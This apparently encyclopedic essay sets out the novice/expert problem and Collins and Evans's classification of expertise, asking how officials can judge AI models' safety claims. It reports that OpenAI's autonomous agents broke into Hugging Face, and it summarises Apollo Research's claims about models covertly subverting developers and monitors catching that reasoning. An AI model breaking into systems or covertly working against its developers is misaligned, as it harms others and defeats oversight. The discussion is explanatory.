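# Judging Experts Without Sharing Their Craft: Interactional Expertise, Referred Expertise and the Evaluation of AI

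## Judging a source that knows more than you

The novice/expert problem belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief. It concerns anyone who has to decide whether to believe a specialist on a question they cannot answer alone. Sociologists of science study the same difficulty by watching how specialists learn their skills and decide which colleagues to take seriously. Plato raised the problem in his dialogue *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from an impostor.

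The modern debate owes much to the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in papers of 1985 and 1991 that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly, but can still gain knowledge. On his account, a patient can learn from a doctor but lacks a good reason for trusting that doctor over another. Alvin Goldman replied in *Experts* (2001) that the novice need not share the expert's reasons for a conclusion (R). The novice may have reasons of a different sort (R*) for thinking that the expert has good reasons, or better ones than a rival has. Much of the later debate is about what R* could consist of and who is in a position to get it.

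Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large number of true beliefs about a field, many more than most people have, and the skill to apply them to new questions. "Superior source" is a broader term for any person or system, including an AI system, that knows more about a matter than whoever has to judge the source.

### A patient and an official

A patient has a slipped disc in her lower back. A surgeon recommends an operation within the month. A physician who runs a rehabilitation clinic recommends exercise and expects the disc to heal without surgery. Both are well qualified, have seen the scan, and can cite trials. The patient cannot read the scan and does not know which trials enrolled people like her. She still has to choose, because putting off the decision amounts to choosing exercise.

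Public disputes often have experts on both sides. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy gives the example of the bivalent booster, a COVID-19 vaccine aimed at two strains of the virus. Some physicians and public health experts urged people to take it, and many epidemiologists and physicians disagreed.

Suppose a government official has to decide whether a public agency may use a new AI model. The company that built the model tells him it is safe and gives him a long document of test results. Unlike the patient, who hears two specialists who can attack each other's arguments, the official hears only from the company, which makes money if he believes it. Goldman built his analysis around rival experts, so the official can't use some of the advice it offers the patient, such as watching how each side responds to the other's objections, until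 he finds someone to argue against the company. He also can't settle the matter by asking the model, because its reliability is in doubt.

### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Goldman explains the difficulty by dividing an expert's statements into two kinds. Esoteric statements, such as "A fragment of this size rarely shrinks without surgery," belong to the expert's field, and a novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements, such as "The surgeon's income depends on how often she operates," lie outside the field, and a novice may be able to check them, either at once or later. An expert's argument consists largely of esoteric statements.

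Some statements are esoteric because the novice does not know the vocabulary, but others are esoteric even though they use only familiar words. A patient who is told "Most people in your condition recover without an operation" can understand the sentence but has no means of checking it. This limits how much plain language can help. Alexi Orchard and Lodoen (2026) recount in *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* that an AI assistant for simplifying court opinions helped non-experts to understand the main features of a ruling. Such help makes a text intelligible, but it does not give readers the means to check it.

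Even a patient who could verify every premise would still have to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and whether some unmentioned fact undercuts them. Her two specialists disagree on both points.

Whether a statement is esoteric depends on one's standpoint, though, and standpoints change. Goldman's example is the prediction that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether it was true, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe on the day of the eclipse will be able to look up and see. Similarly, the claim that a treatment will work is esoteric before a mechanic treats a faulty car or a doctor treats a sick patient, but afterwards a novice can watch the car or the patient recover faster than untreated cases do. Guesswork is unlikely to explain repeated success, because a doctor has to pick one medicine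 out of tens of thousands. A novice can therefore come to know that someone is an expert without becoming one.

This is of limited help to the patient with the bad back, because she has to decide before she knows the outcome. Even afterwards, she will have seen only one result of one treatment, and if she recovers after surgery, she will not know whether she would have recovered without it. She needs other patients' results, and she depends on specialists for those too.

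The official's position is harder still, because an eclipse prediction can be checked on a known date, while a claim of safety covers everything that a model may do in circumstances nobody has listed. Six months without an incident are consistent with a safe model, but also with an unsafe one that has not yet been in circumstances that would make it fail. A failure settles the question for outsiders. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recalls how outsiders learned in the summer of 2026 that autonomous agents built by the AI company OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before the break-in, nobody outside OpenAI could have said much about how well the company's safeguards contained its agents.

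OpenAI has since named some of the claims it wants outsiders to examine. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations that will assess its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes in full. In summary, the claims are that training did not reward models for subversion (working covertly against their developers' intentions), that hard testing does not bring subversion out, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An official can understand all four, but to check any of them he would need training data, unreleased models, logs of internal use and the skill to interpret them.

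### Tacit knowledge and socialisation

Even if the developer gave him all of it, the documents would not contain everything that its engineers know. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people do not or cannot write down, and that they pass on by contact with others who have it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named it, and the stock example is the cyclist who balances without being able to explain how. The British sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found it in physics laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970 that it could run a gas laser at atmospheric pressure, and in the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the device or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a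 laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who came from one. Collins gave an example of what the visits taught in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire from a heavy capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. A builder with only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but a visitor saw that a metal frame held it close to the electrode.

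Collins did not claim, however, that building the laser from published sources was impossible, and he also recorded that scientists kept details from competitors. Some of the missing knowledge could therefore have been put into words, as Collins did for the wire in a few sentences half a century later. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) distinguishes knowledge that people could describe if they took the trouble, things that bodies can do without a description, such as balancing on a bicycle, and knowledge that belongs to a whole society, such as the rules of a language. Even knowledge that can be described may spread slowly. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) reports that Western scientists took twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how well sapphire sustains a vibration, and he attributes the delay partly to gaps in tacit knowledge.

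Socialisation is the process of learning a group's ways of speaking and judging by living or working among its members. A person can learn to balance on a bicycle in an empty car park, but riding in traffic takes a grasp of unspoken conventions, which cyclists pick up among other road users. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* notes that these conventions vary from place to place and culture to culture. Specialists learn their field's conventions in a similar way. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins includes among them the knowledge of which published work to take seriously and which to ignore. The patient can therefore read every paper that her two specialists have read and still not know which ones their colleagues stopped believing years ago. Collins adds that people far from the work are more certain about it. Outsiders tend to see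 a piece of science as either perfect or worthless, while the people who do it see something messier.

Harry Collins ran into the limits of outside observation in his own research. Standing in the laboratory, he could easily tell when a laser worked, because the beam was strong enough to make the wall smoke. In 1972 he toured North American laboratories, some of which were trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts, and found that he could not tell a working detector from a broken one. The physicists could not agree either, because they were divided over whether a good detector should be registering anything at all. Judging the safety of an AI model is more like judging the detector, since evaluators have no such visible sign of success and may disagree about what a passed test shows.

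### Ways forward

Levy distinguishes two broad strategies for a novice whose experts disagree, assessing the issue and assessing the experts. In practice, someone in the position of the patient or the official can try about four things.

One way to judge experts is to learn enough to follow them. Goldman assumes this option away, because time, cost or ability will keep most novices from becoming experts before they have to decide. Levy also thinks it unpromising, but he allows that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than producing one, since the chooser can build on whatever the rivals agree about. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans, whose classification of expertise is the usual reference, describe a demanding version called interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language gained through long immersion among its practitioners. Collins has spent decades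 among gravitational-wave physicists, but a patient may have only a month to decide.

A judge may also have what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, expertise gained in one field and applied in another. An official who spent years certifying aircraft, for example, has probably learned to notice when a test plan leaves out the awkward cases, and he may notice the same omission in a safety document about software.

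Outsiders can also judge an expert by outward signs: credentials, track record, agreement among specialists, and interests that might bias a verdict. These make up most of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. AI makes such signs harder to interpret. Orchard and Lodoen argue that a chatbot's instant and seemingly authorless text has an "aura of expertise" that persuades users of its truth. They base this on an analysis of how chatbots present information, not an experiment on users, so the size of the effect is an open question. The worry is still reasonable, because a confident, well-organised answer used to be some evidence, though weak, that its author had studied the subject.

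Finally, the judge can rely on an intermediary to do one of these things. The patient has a family doctor who knows both specialists. A jury has a trial judge who decides which experts it will hear. The official can turn to a body that tests AI systems and is independent of the companies that built them. Goldman closed his paper by asking what kinds of intermediary would help, and left the question open. Relying on an intermediary does not remove the difficulty, since the patient now has to judge her family doctor. It also raises the question of what intermediaries must be able to do themselves. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, as quoted on the web page *Collins*, Collins reports that no scientist built a working laser when the informant was a "middle man". But building a laser takes more than judging one, so the finding does not show how much an intermediary needs to know to judge.

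### Why AI presses the question in late 2026

Officials who want a second opinion on an AI model have few places to get one. Sweta Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. The United States government has its own testing body, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but on 8 November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that the body's officials had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its technical advice may be as good as before, but anyone who relies on it now also has to consider its interests.

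Other surgeons can examine the work of a patient's surgeon, but a sufficiently capable AI system may know more about some matters than anyone available to check it, including its developers. The public then relies on the official, the official on an evaluator, and the evaluator partly on the developer's records, while all of them rely on claims about a system that in some respect knows more than any of them. A series of judges who each rely on the next is a chain of judgment.

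### Four views of what a judge needs

Writers on expertise hold four views on how much of a source's expertise a judge must share. One, which draws on Collins and Evans's idea of interactional expertise, is that fluency in the experts' language is enough, even for someone who could never do the work. A stricter view requires contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of the field. A third is that experience in another field carries over. The fourth, closest to Goldman's, is that a careful outsider can judge by outward signs alone, though Levy and others deny this.

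These views conflict on several narrower questions. One is whether people who have never practised a skill can pass for practitioners under expert questioning, which Collins and his colleagues test with an experiment called the Imitation Game. Another is how well trial judges without scientific training filter scientific testimony. Philosophers and sociologists also dispute whether an expert has to belong to a community of experts, a question that bears on AI systems. The practical disputes about those systems concern how much independent evaluators can find out, who vouches for the evaluators, and how long a chain of judgment can be before a layperson has no good reason to trust the verdict.

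## Collins and Evans's classification of expertise

An official who has to decide about an AI model will hear from the company's engineers, university scientists, worried citizens and perhaps a reporter. Collins and Evans built their classification to sort out such people's different claims to be heard. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they asked who should contribute to technical decisions that affect the public, such as whether to accept a quarry near a village or to prefer nuclear power to coal. They wrote that letting everyone decide may lead to paralysis, but that the public may refuse to go along with decisions made only by specialists.

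### Who may contribute

The waves in the title are stages in the social study of science. In the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists mostly took scientists' authority for granted, often even when scientists spoke about fields other than their own. From the early 1970s, a new generation, Collins among them, showed that experiments and scientific method do not end disputes by themselves, because scientists also rely on ordinary social judgments about one another. That finding made it easier to argue that more people should contribute to technical decisions, but it gave no reason to set a limit on who could. Collins and Evans call this the Problem of Extension. Waiting for scientists to agree does not solve it, since politicians usually have to decide before then.

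Collins and Evans count people as experts if they have relevant specialist experience, with or without certificates. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction, because anyone with that experience is an expert. Such people form small groups within the public. By the same rule, scientists who speak outside their specialism have the same rights as other citizens but no special technical standing. Collins and Evans accept that citizens should have a say as voters or as people affected by the decision, but they treat this as a political right that does not depend on technical knowledge.

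Collins and Evans take their main example from Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers had no formal qualifications, but they knew a great deal about the ecology of sheep and what rainwater does on high ground. They had also farmed near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant for decades, so they had long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grass. Collins and Evans judged that the farmers' expertise in some respects exceeded that of the government scientists who came to advise them and were reluctant to listen.

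According to Collins and Evans, the scientists could have combined their knowledge with the farmers' by learning to talk with them about sheep, and the farmers would not have had to learn radiation physics. They add that whichever side learns the other's language must take responsibility for putting the knowledge together. If the scientists would not do this, the farmers needed a go-between who could speak to both sides, such as a scientist from Greenpeace or Wynne himself.

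### From the beer mat to the laboratory

In 2002 Collins and Evans distinguished three levels of expertise, which they drew from their own work. A sociologist starting to study a laboratory has no expertise in its science. With effort, some learn enough to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists, and occasionally one learns enough to contribute to the science. Their 2007 book, *Rethinking Expertise*, expanded these levels into a "periodic table of expertises" based on tacit knowledge. According to a set of online notes, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, the table's rows run from what everyone can do to the signs outsiders use to identify an expert.

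| Row | Entries |
|---|---|
| Ubiquitous expertises | Abilities that nearly every member of a society has |
| Dispositions | Interactive ability, reflective ability |
| Specialist expertises | Beer-mat knowledge, popular understanding, primary-source knowledge, interactional expertise, contributory expertise |
| Meta-expertises | Ubiquitous discrimination, local discrimination, technical connoisseurship, downward discrimination, referred expertise |
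| Meta-criteria | Credentials, track record, experience |

Speaking one's native language is the standard example of a ubiquitous expertise. It is easy to overlook because everybody has it, but Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that fluent English is unremarkable in England and a valuable skill in France. Driving a car was also once a rare accomplishment. On his account, a skill is an expertise however many people share it, and that number depends on the time and place. He adds that people who overlook ubiquitous expertise misjudge computers, for which fluent speech was then still "a distant dream", though chatbots have since made that example out of date.

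The two dispositions, the ability to converse with outsiders and the ability to reflect on one's own work, help people use what they know. A surgeon needs both abilities to discuss an operation with a hospital manager, even if she speaks the language of her field perfectly.

The specialist row has five levels. The lowest, beer-mat knowledge, is named after a beer mat that carried a short explanation of how a hologram works. Someone who has read it can answer a question in a pub quiz, as Physics World's *spot the physicist* puts it, but cannot do anything else with the information.

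Popular understanding goes deeper because it includes some grasp of what the ideas mean. People get it from books, magazines and broadcasts. It works well for settled science, so a good magazine article can explain to the patient with the bad back what a slipped disc is. The article will probably be a poor guide to when to operate, because that question is still disputed and writers for the public have to simplify, which removes most of the detail of a dispute.

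Primary-source knowledge comes from reading the specialists' own journals. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, gained this kind of knowledge by reading scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT. He decided to bar public hospitals and clinics from using the drug to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their children. In an abstract in Cardiff University's *Publications*, Martin Weinel argues that Mbeki's reading led him to present the claims of a few mavericks as a serious side in the debate, at tragic cost to tens of thousands of babies. The papers were real and Mbeki could read them, but he didn't know which ones HIV researchers had stopped taking seriously.

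The most important break in the table comes between primary-source knowledge and the next level, interactional expertise. Anyone with a general education and access to a library can reach the first three levels alone. Going further requires the specialists' tacit knowledge, which a person gains by spending time with them. Three interpreters between Japanese and Portuguese did this in the steel industry, where they helped a Japanese company transfer its technology to a Brazilian one for more than 30 years. Rodrigo Ribeiro, who studied them, says that the job required interactional expertise in steelmaking. The interpreters did not make steel, but they spent much of their time close to people who did, so we cannot tell from their case how much they learned from talk alone. Collins and Evans hold that talk can be enough for sound technical judgment.

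Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work, such as a surgeon's ability to operate or the Cumbrian farmers' ability to raise sheep. Some of what these experts do is the same every time, and a machine can copy it. Other actions depend on a sense of the social situation. Cardiff University's *Key Concepts* gives the example of a greeting, which means something different when repeated to the same acquaintance a minute later. In 2002 Collins and Evans left open whether a contributory expert must also have interactional expertise. They later decided that all contributory experts have it, because people learn a craft through the language of those who practise it.

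### Judging other people's expertise

Meta-expertise is expertise in judging experts, and the table divides it by whether the judge needs any understanding of the subject. Ubiquitous and local discrimination require none. The judge decides whom to trust on social grounds, and that decision settles what he believes about nuclear waste or a vaccine. Collins and Evans call this transmuted expertise because it turns a social judgment into a technical one. Technical connoisseurship, downward discrimination and referred expertise draw on some understanding of the work itself.

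Ubiquitous discrimination is the everyday sense of whom to believe, which people apply to politicians and sales staff as well as scientists. The best example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place near room temperature. In 2002 Collins and Evans observed that most reasonably literate people knew that scientists had tried it and rejected it. Martin Fleischmann, who had co-founded the field and knew far more about it than they did, still believed in it. The public was right because it ignored his qualifications and relied on what it had heard in the media about scientific opinion.

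Collins and Evans later took a much lower view. With Weinel, they called everyday judgments of an expert's demeanour too unreliable to count as a contribution to a technical question. The earlier and later views are compatible if they apply to different situations. An outsider can often tell that a scientific community has reached agreement, but how confidently each speaker talks does little to settle a question on which the community is still divided.

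Local discrimination relies on knowledge that only some people have because of where they live or work. People near Sellafield doubted official reassurances about the plant because they knew that its management had been less than open in the past, and they needed no nuclear physics to do so. Similarly, a laboratory worker can catch a colleague inventing measurements without understanding the theory behind the experiment. Reporting the fraud can affect the science more than the neighbours' distrust does, because scientists will discard the invented data. Distrust alone is weaker evidence, since an institution that has misled people before may be telling the truth this time.

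A technical connoisseur can recognize good work without being able to do it. An architect who has never laid a tile can see whether a bathroom wall is tiled well, and a wine buff who has never made wine can judge a vintage. Collins and Evans think that this works best where people make things for others to use or enjoy. They leave the final judgment of a painting or a kitchen to critics and customers, and that of a scientific result to scientists.

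Downward discrimination is the ability to recognise someone who knows less than oneself. For example, a protester against genetically modified crops argued that the plants would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers to develop them. A listener needs to know very little science to see the mistake.

Referred expertise is the skill that a manager who has run one kind of scientific project, such as building a large telescope, brings to running another kind. The name comes from referred pain, such as leg pain caused by a back injury.

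The last row consists of outward signs. Credentials are the easiest to check, but they leave out people like the sheep farmers and can include people who lack the relevant expertise. In an abstract on the Cardiff University list, Lekelia Jenkins concluded from a study of attempts to stop American tuna boats from killing dolphins that formal credentials did not reliably show who had the necessary expertise. A track record is no help in judging people who are new to public debate, as the farmers were, or in new fields where nobody has one. Experience is the best of the three, according to the notes on the table, though it guarantees nothing. Collins and Evans remarked in 2002 that a person may have huge experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it. By 2016 Collins did not consider these criteria very important. He thought it mattered more to know which part of society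 to trust on a subject, for example astronomers and not astrologers on the stars.

### The revisions of 2015 and 2016

As the idea of interactional expertise spread, Plaisance and Kennedy proposed a looser definition that would let ordinary citizens qualify more easily and so gain a hearing in technical debates. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, objected that this would bring back the Problem of Extension, since people could claim a technical say by using the term without showing that they had the ability. They kept the demanding meaning and distinguished two kinds, special and ubiquitous. Interactional expertise in general is fluency in a specialist language, and practitioners have it too. A special interactional expert has the fluency without the practical ability, like a sociologist among physicists or a sports coach who never played. Ubiquitous interactional expertise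 is what large groups have about each other's lives. Men and women, for example, understand a good deal about experiences they cannot share, mostly because they talk to each other. Collins and Evans admit that they don't know exactly where the special kind shades into the ubiquitous.

In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) tried to list every way a person can contribute to a technical decision. Their list includes two ways of judging experts that Collins and Weinel introduced in 2011 and that are missing from the 2007 table. The first, domain-specific discrimination, is insiders' ability to judge whom to trust in their own field. Gravitational-wave physicists told Collins that when they assessed a colleague's result, they considered such things as his honesty in an earlier partnership, his past failures, the size of his university and his nationality. The physicists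 turn these social judgments into technical ones, but outsiders would have difficulty copying them because most of the information circulates only within the field. Some of the criteria also look more like prejudice than evidence, and the physicists' answers don't show how well the criteria worked.

Sociological discrimination is the skill of a social scientist who knows a field well enough to say whether an apparent controversy is real. Weinel applied it to South Africa, arguing that researchers were not seriously divided over the drugs Mbeki questioned, and that a social scientist familiar with HIV research in the late 1990s could have said so. Someone who hasn't learned the field might count citations instead. Collins and colleagues accept that this sometimes works for established papers, but it gives little early warning and misses experts who aren't cited, such as sheep farmers.

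Collins and colleagues also split referred expertise in two. Technical referred expertise is technical knowledge from one field that someone uses in another, as when a high-energy physicist moves to gravitational waves. It requires interactional expertise in the new field, because the physicist has to see how her knowledge fits her new colleagues' work. Referred discrimination is a skill in dealing with specialists and does not require interactional expertise in their field. An experienced manager, for example, knows that scientists who champion an approach tend to insist that rival ideas will fail and that their own is simple and ready to use, and he has learned when to discount this. In 2007 Collins and Evans had classed all referred expertise with the judgments that draw on technical understanding. Collins and colleagues later describe referred discrimination as an understanding of scientists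 as human beings, not of their science, which brings it closer to the judgments that draw on social understanding.

### Judging upwards

Collins and Evans's categories help least when a person's source knows more than he does. According to the notes on the 2007 table, judgments that draw on technical understanding run downwards only, from the more expert to the less, while social judgments can run in any direction. To see that the protester was wrong about radioactive crops, a listener had to know something that the protester did not. A listener who knows less than the speaker cannot tell a mistake from a point that he has failed to follow. The official can therefore dismiss a campaigner who says that a chatbot reads minds through the screen, but he can't judge the engineers who built it in the same way, let alone a model that knows more than they do.

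Downward discrimination also requires the judge to know who has more expertise in the subject under discussion. The government scientists in Cumbria treated the farmers as people who knew less than they did. They were right about radiation but wrong about sheep, and they would not have learned this from their own training. Collins and colleagues mostly use downward discrimination as a minimum standard that lets people in a technical discussion decide that a claim is not worth pursuing. The Cumbrian case suggests that even for this modest use, the judge should ask what the discussion is about before excluding anyone.

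Some of the other entries do let people judge experts who know more than they do, but each has limits. The architect can judge a tiler who knows far more about tiling only because he can look at the finished wall. Users of an AI model can tell in the same way whether it writes a good letter, but the official cannot find out this way whether it is safe. Through local discrimination, he may know that a company has broken its word before, which is a reason for caution but not evidence about how the present model works. The manager's ability to detect overconfidence has the same limitation. To judge the technical claims themselves, the official has to move up the row of specialist expertises, and the higher levels take years to reach.

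### Several fields at once

All this assumes that the official knows which specialty is relevant. A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) objected that Collins and Evans's scheme suits problems to which one specialty is clearly relevant, and fits less well when several compete. The reviewer's example was Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Thousands of people sued over birth defects they blamed on it, and judges had to decide whether to listen to epidemiologists, researchers who had tested the drug on animals, chemists who reasoned from its structure, or statisticians who pooled earlier studies. The table can help to rank people within each of these fields, but it doesn't show how much weight a judge should give animal tests against epidemiology.

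Collins and Evans had already conceded much of this in 2002. They wrote that someone has to decide which fields are relevant before anyone can pick out the experts within a field, and that they had almost nothing to say about that choice. By 2016 they had more to say. Collins and colleagues called the step of deciding which kinds of expertise a question needs "technical formulation". The scientists in Cumbria had in effect asked about the half-lives of radioactive isotopes and how the isotopes interact with soil and plants, which left the farmers out. If they had asked about sheep farming on radioactive pastures, they would have had to include the farmers.

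Somebody still has to choose the question, and Collins and colleagues think neither the public nor the specialists can do it alone. They cite lay support for the discredited cancer drug Laetrile as a warning about the public, and the case of the sheep farmers as a warning about specialists. They would give the task to a panel of practitioners from the field concerned and social scientists who understand expertise. They call this panel "The Owls", because owls can turn their heads to look both ways. The proposal would help once people broadly agree on which field is relevant. In the Bendectin cases they did not, and choosing the practitioners in such a case partly decides the question before the panel meets.

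The reviewer also found the word "contributory" obscure, and asked whether it covers the technicians who calibrate the instruments or the panels that review grants. Collins and colleagues admit to a similar difficulty. They regard journal reviewers and members of committees that judge research as mainly interactional experts, since reviewers have rarely done the exact work they assess. Yet reviewers plainly contribute to their fields. The three authors say they have not found where to draw the line, and they call the problem philosophically irritating but harmless in practice. It may be harmless for most purposes, but it matters more to the question of whether a judge must be able to do the work, because reviewing is judging, and it falls where interactional and contributory expertise are hard to separate.

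### A science journalist in the table

Suppose a newspaper reporter with a history degree starts to cover HIV research. She already has ubiquitous expertise, including a practised sense of when people are avoiding a question. Press releases give her beer-mat knowledge of a new drug, and a couple of good books give her a popular understanding of how the virus attacks the immune system. Once she begins to read the journals, she has about as much expertise as Mbeki had. She may be most misleading at this stage, because she can now quote real papers without knowing which ones the researchers disregard.

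A journalist who goes to HIV research conferences year after year, argues with researchers about trial design and hears what they say about each other may become a special interactional expert. Collins and Evans give "high level journalists" as an example, but a reporter who covers a different science every week will not reach this level. For people who think they have reached it, Collins and Evans suggest a thought experiment: could they pass for a researcher if the questions covered only the technical substance, and if not, what kind of question would catch them out? The journalist still has no contributory expertise in HIV research, because she has never run a trial, though she does have it in journalism.

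By now she can judge many people. When a politician cites a printout from the internet, she can see that he knows less than she does. She has also acquired some domain-specific discrimination, and knows whose results other researchers wait to see repeated before trusting them. But if two leading virologists disagree about a new drug, both know more than she does. She can report how opinion divides and perhaps say whether the dispute is real, but she has no technical means of settling it for her readers.

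Then her editor moves her to artificial intelligence. Her knowledge of clinical trials might be useful there, for example in noticing that a company has tested its model without a comparison group. To use it properly as technical referred expertise, she would first have to learn how people who test models talk and what they already account for. Until then she has referred discrimination, above all a wariness of researchers who say their own method is ready and everyone else's will fail. An editor who judged her by the meta-criteria would see long experience in a different field, but no computer science credentials or track record on AI.

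## The view that fluency in experts' talk is enough

After her years among HIV researchers, the journalist could follow their arguments but could not settle a dispute between two leading virologists. Collins and Evans hold that an outsider who goes further than she did and becomes fully fluent in a field's language can make technical judgments as good as those of its practitioners, without ever having done the work.

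### How talk can carry an understanding of practice

The argument starts from a 1958 book by the philosopher Peter Winch, who drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Winch argued that people's actions and concepts can only be understood together. Surgeons' behaviour in an operating theatre, for example, has to be understood along with the idea of a germ. Collins and Evans conclude that a group's language and practices together produce its understanding of the world, and they follow Wittgenstein in calling the combination a form of life.

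Collins and Evans add what they call the separation principle. Language and practice depend on each other in a group, but an individual can learn the language without the practice. There would be no language of tennis if nobody played, yet someone who spends long enough talking with tennis players can come to understand the game without playing it. Collins and Evans use "understanding" to mean what a person can show by answering questions well in conversation, and they accept that nobody learns to serve by talking about it.

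Collins first published the idea in 1996, in a review of a book by Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who held that a computer could not be intelligent without a body. Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Lions' knees do not bend as ours do, so a language made by lions would not include chairs as we know them. Collins replied that this is true of lions as a group, but that a cub able to converse and raised among people would learn to recognise chairs as it learned to talk, even though it could not sit on one. The lion only illustrates the principle, since nobody can run the experiment.

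Collins and Evans think people can learn so much from talk because a language is more than a stock of facts. Speaking a field's language is itself a practice, full of tacit knowledge, and people learn it as they learn any practice, by spending time with those who are good at it. Collins's first full paper on the subject, *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), placed interactional expertise between bodily skills and knowledge that people can state in sentences.

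The most persuasive step in the argument starts from Collins's observation that in a large field such as gravitational-wave detection, each specialist masters only one or two of the many practical jobs and coordinates with everyone else by talking. Each must therefore understand a great deal of work that he has never tried. A fluent outsider lacks only the specialist's experience of his own work, so he is not much worse off. This step has a gap, because a specialist may use that experience to make sense of what he hears about the other jobs, and the outsider cannot. People who think that judging requires practical experience emphasize this difference.

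An outsider who can understand the practices through talk can also judge them, because much technical judgment takes place in talk. Collins attended high-level meetings on gravitational-wave physics at the US National Science Foundation, which funds the research. Nobody did calculations or experiments there. At most, people reported the overall results, which a fluent outsider could follow. Collins told Robert Crease of *Physics World* that such a person does more than "talk the talk" but less than "walk the walk", and suggested the phrase "walking the talk".

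### The strong interactional hypothesis

In 2007 Collins and Evans stated the claim in its most ambitious form, the strong interactional hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a person with only interactional expertise in a field can, in principle, become so fluent in its language that they are indistinguishable from a full contributory expert "in any test involving language alone". "In principle" allows for the possibility that hardly anyone gets that far, and the last phrase rules out tests at the laboratory bench. Because the hypothesis is only about fluency, anyone who wants to conclude that fluency is enough for a judge must also accept that judging is something people can do in words.

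Collins gives the example of a person who has been blind and confined to a wheelchair since birth. Through long and intensive conversation with tennis players, this person could in principle understand tennis as well as a lifelong player.

Collins and Evans call the hypothesis a bold conjecture, the philosopher Karl Popper's term for a claim that goes well beyond the evidence and invites refutation. They say that they did not really believe it themselves, and that they tested blind people in the Imitation Game to find where it broke down and were surprised when it did not. The hypothesis is also difficult to test. Someone who passes may have learned partly by watching or doing, and defenders can blame almost any failure on too little contact with practitioners, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute than one would like.

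Collins has since suggested limiting the claim to people who have been unable to take part in a practice from early in life, rather than from birth. Some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops, and children who grow up without human company never learn to speak fluently. A person with certain limitations from birth might therefore never grasp some aspects of tennis, however much he talked about it.

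The first evidence for the hypothesis came from Madeleine, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been almost totally disabled from birth, yet according to Sacks she spoke with complete fluency. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, cited her against Dreyfus to show that people can learn language without a normally functioning body. Collins agreed, but still thought that computers could not be intelligent because nobody could socialise them. Language models have made that conclusion debatable again.

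Madeleine is weak evidence. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks is not a reliable source on this point, because he wrote about her for a different purpose. In *The trouble with Madeleine*, Collins (2004) was already answering critics who thought he had paid too little attention to the body. Rodrigo Ribeiro, who studied the steel interpreters, and his co-author Lima later objected that Madeleine had a good deal of bodily and social experience, since other people fed, washed and carried her, and she was a daughter and a friend. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) accepted this description for the sake of argument and asked where her understanding of other people's lives came from, if not from conversation. That is a good reply about everyday life, since nobody suggests that she could talk only about her own needs, but it does not show that she could have learned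 physics in the same way.

### An argument about noise

For physics, Collins relies on his own case. He had not studied the subject beyond A-level, the examination that British pupils take at about eighteen, but he noticed at lunch with gravitational-wave physicists that he could keep up with the conversation. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build gravitational-wave detectors. Collins and Evans later published part of the transcript to show what they mean by fluency.

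Each detector sends laser light down two arms at right angles and compares the light that returns. A passing gravitational wave changes the arms' lengths by a tiny fraction, and anything else that disturbs the signal is noise. LIGO's scientists had already built a prototype with 40-metre arms. One of them, Bob Spero, had become disaffected with the project and thought they needed to learn more about noise from the prototype before spending about $100 million on the big machines. Collins put Spero's case to Barish.

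Barish replied that the prototype could already measure a displacement of 10⁻¹⁹ metres, which was all he asked of the large detectors. A wave stretches an arm in proportion to the arm's length, so arms a hundred times longer would make the detector a hundred times more sensitive and bring LIGO to its target of 10⁻²¹. He called this step engineering. The prototype's noise might contain an unexplained factor of two, he said, but nothing like a factor of twenty.

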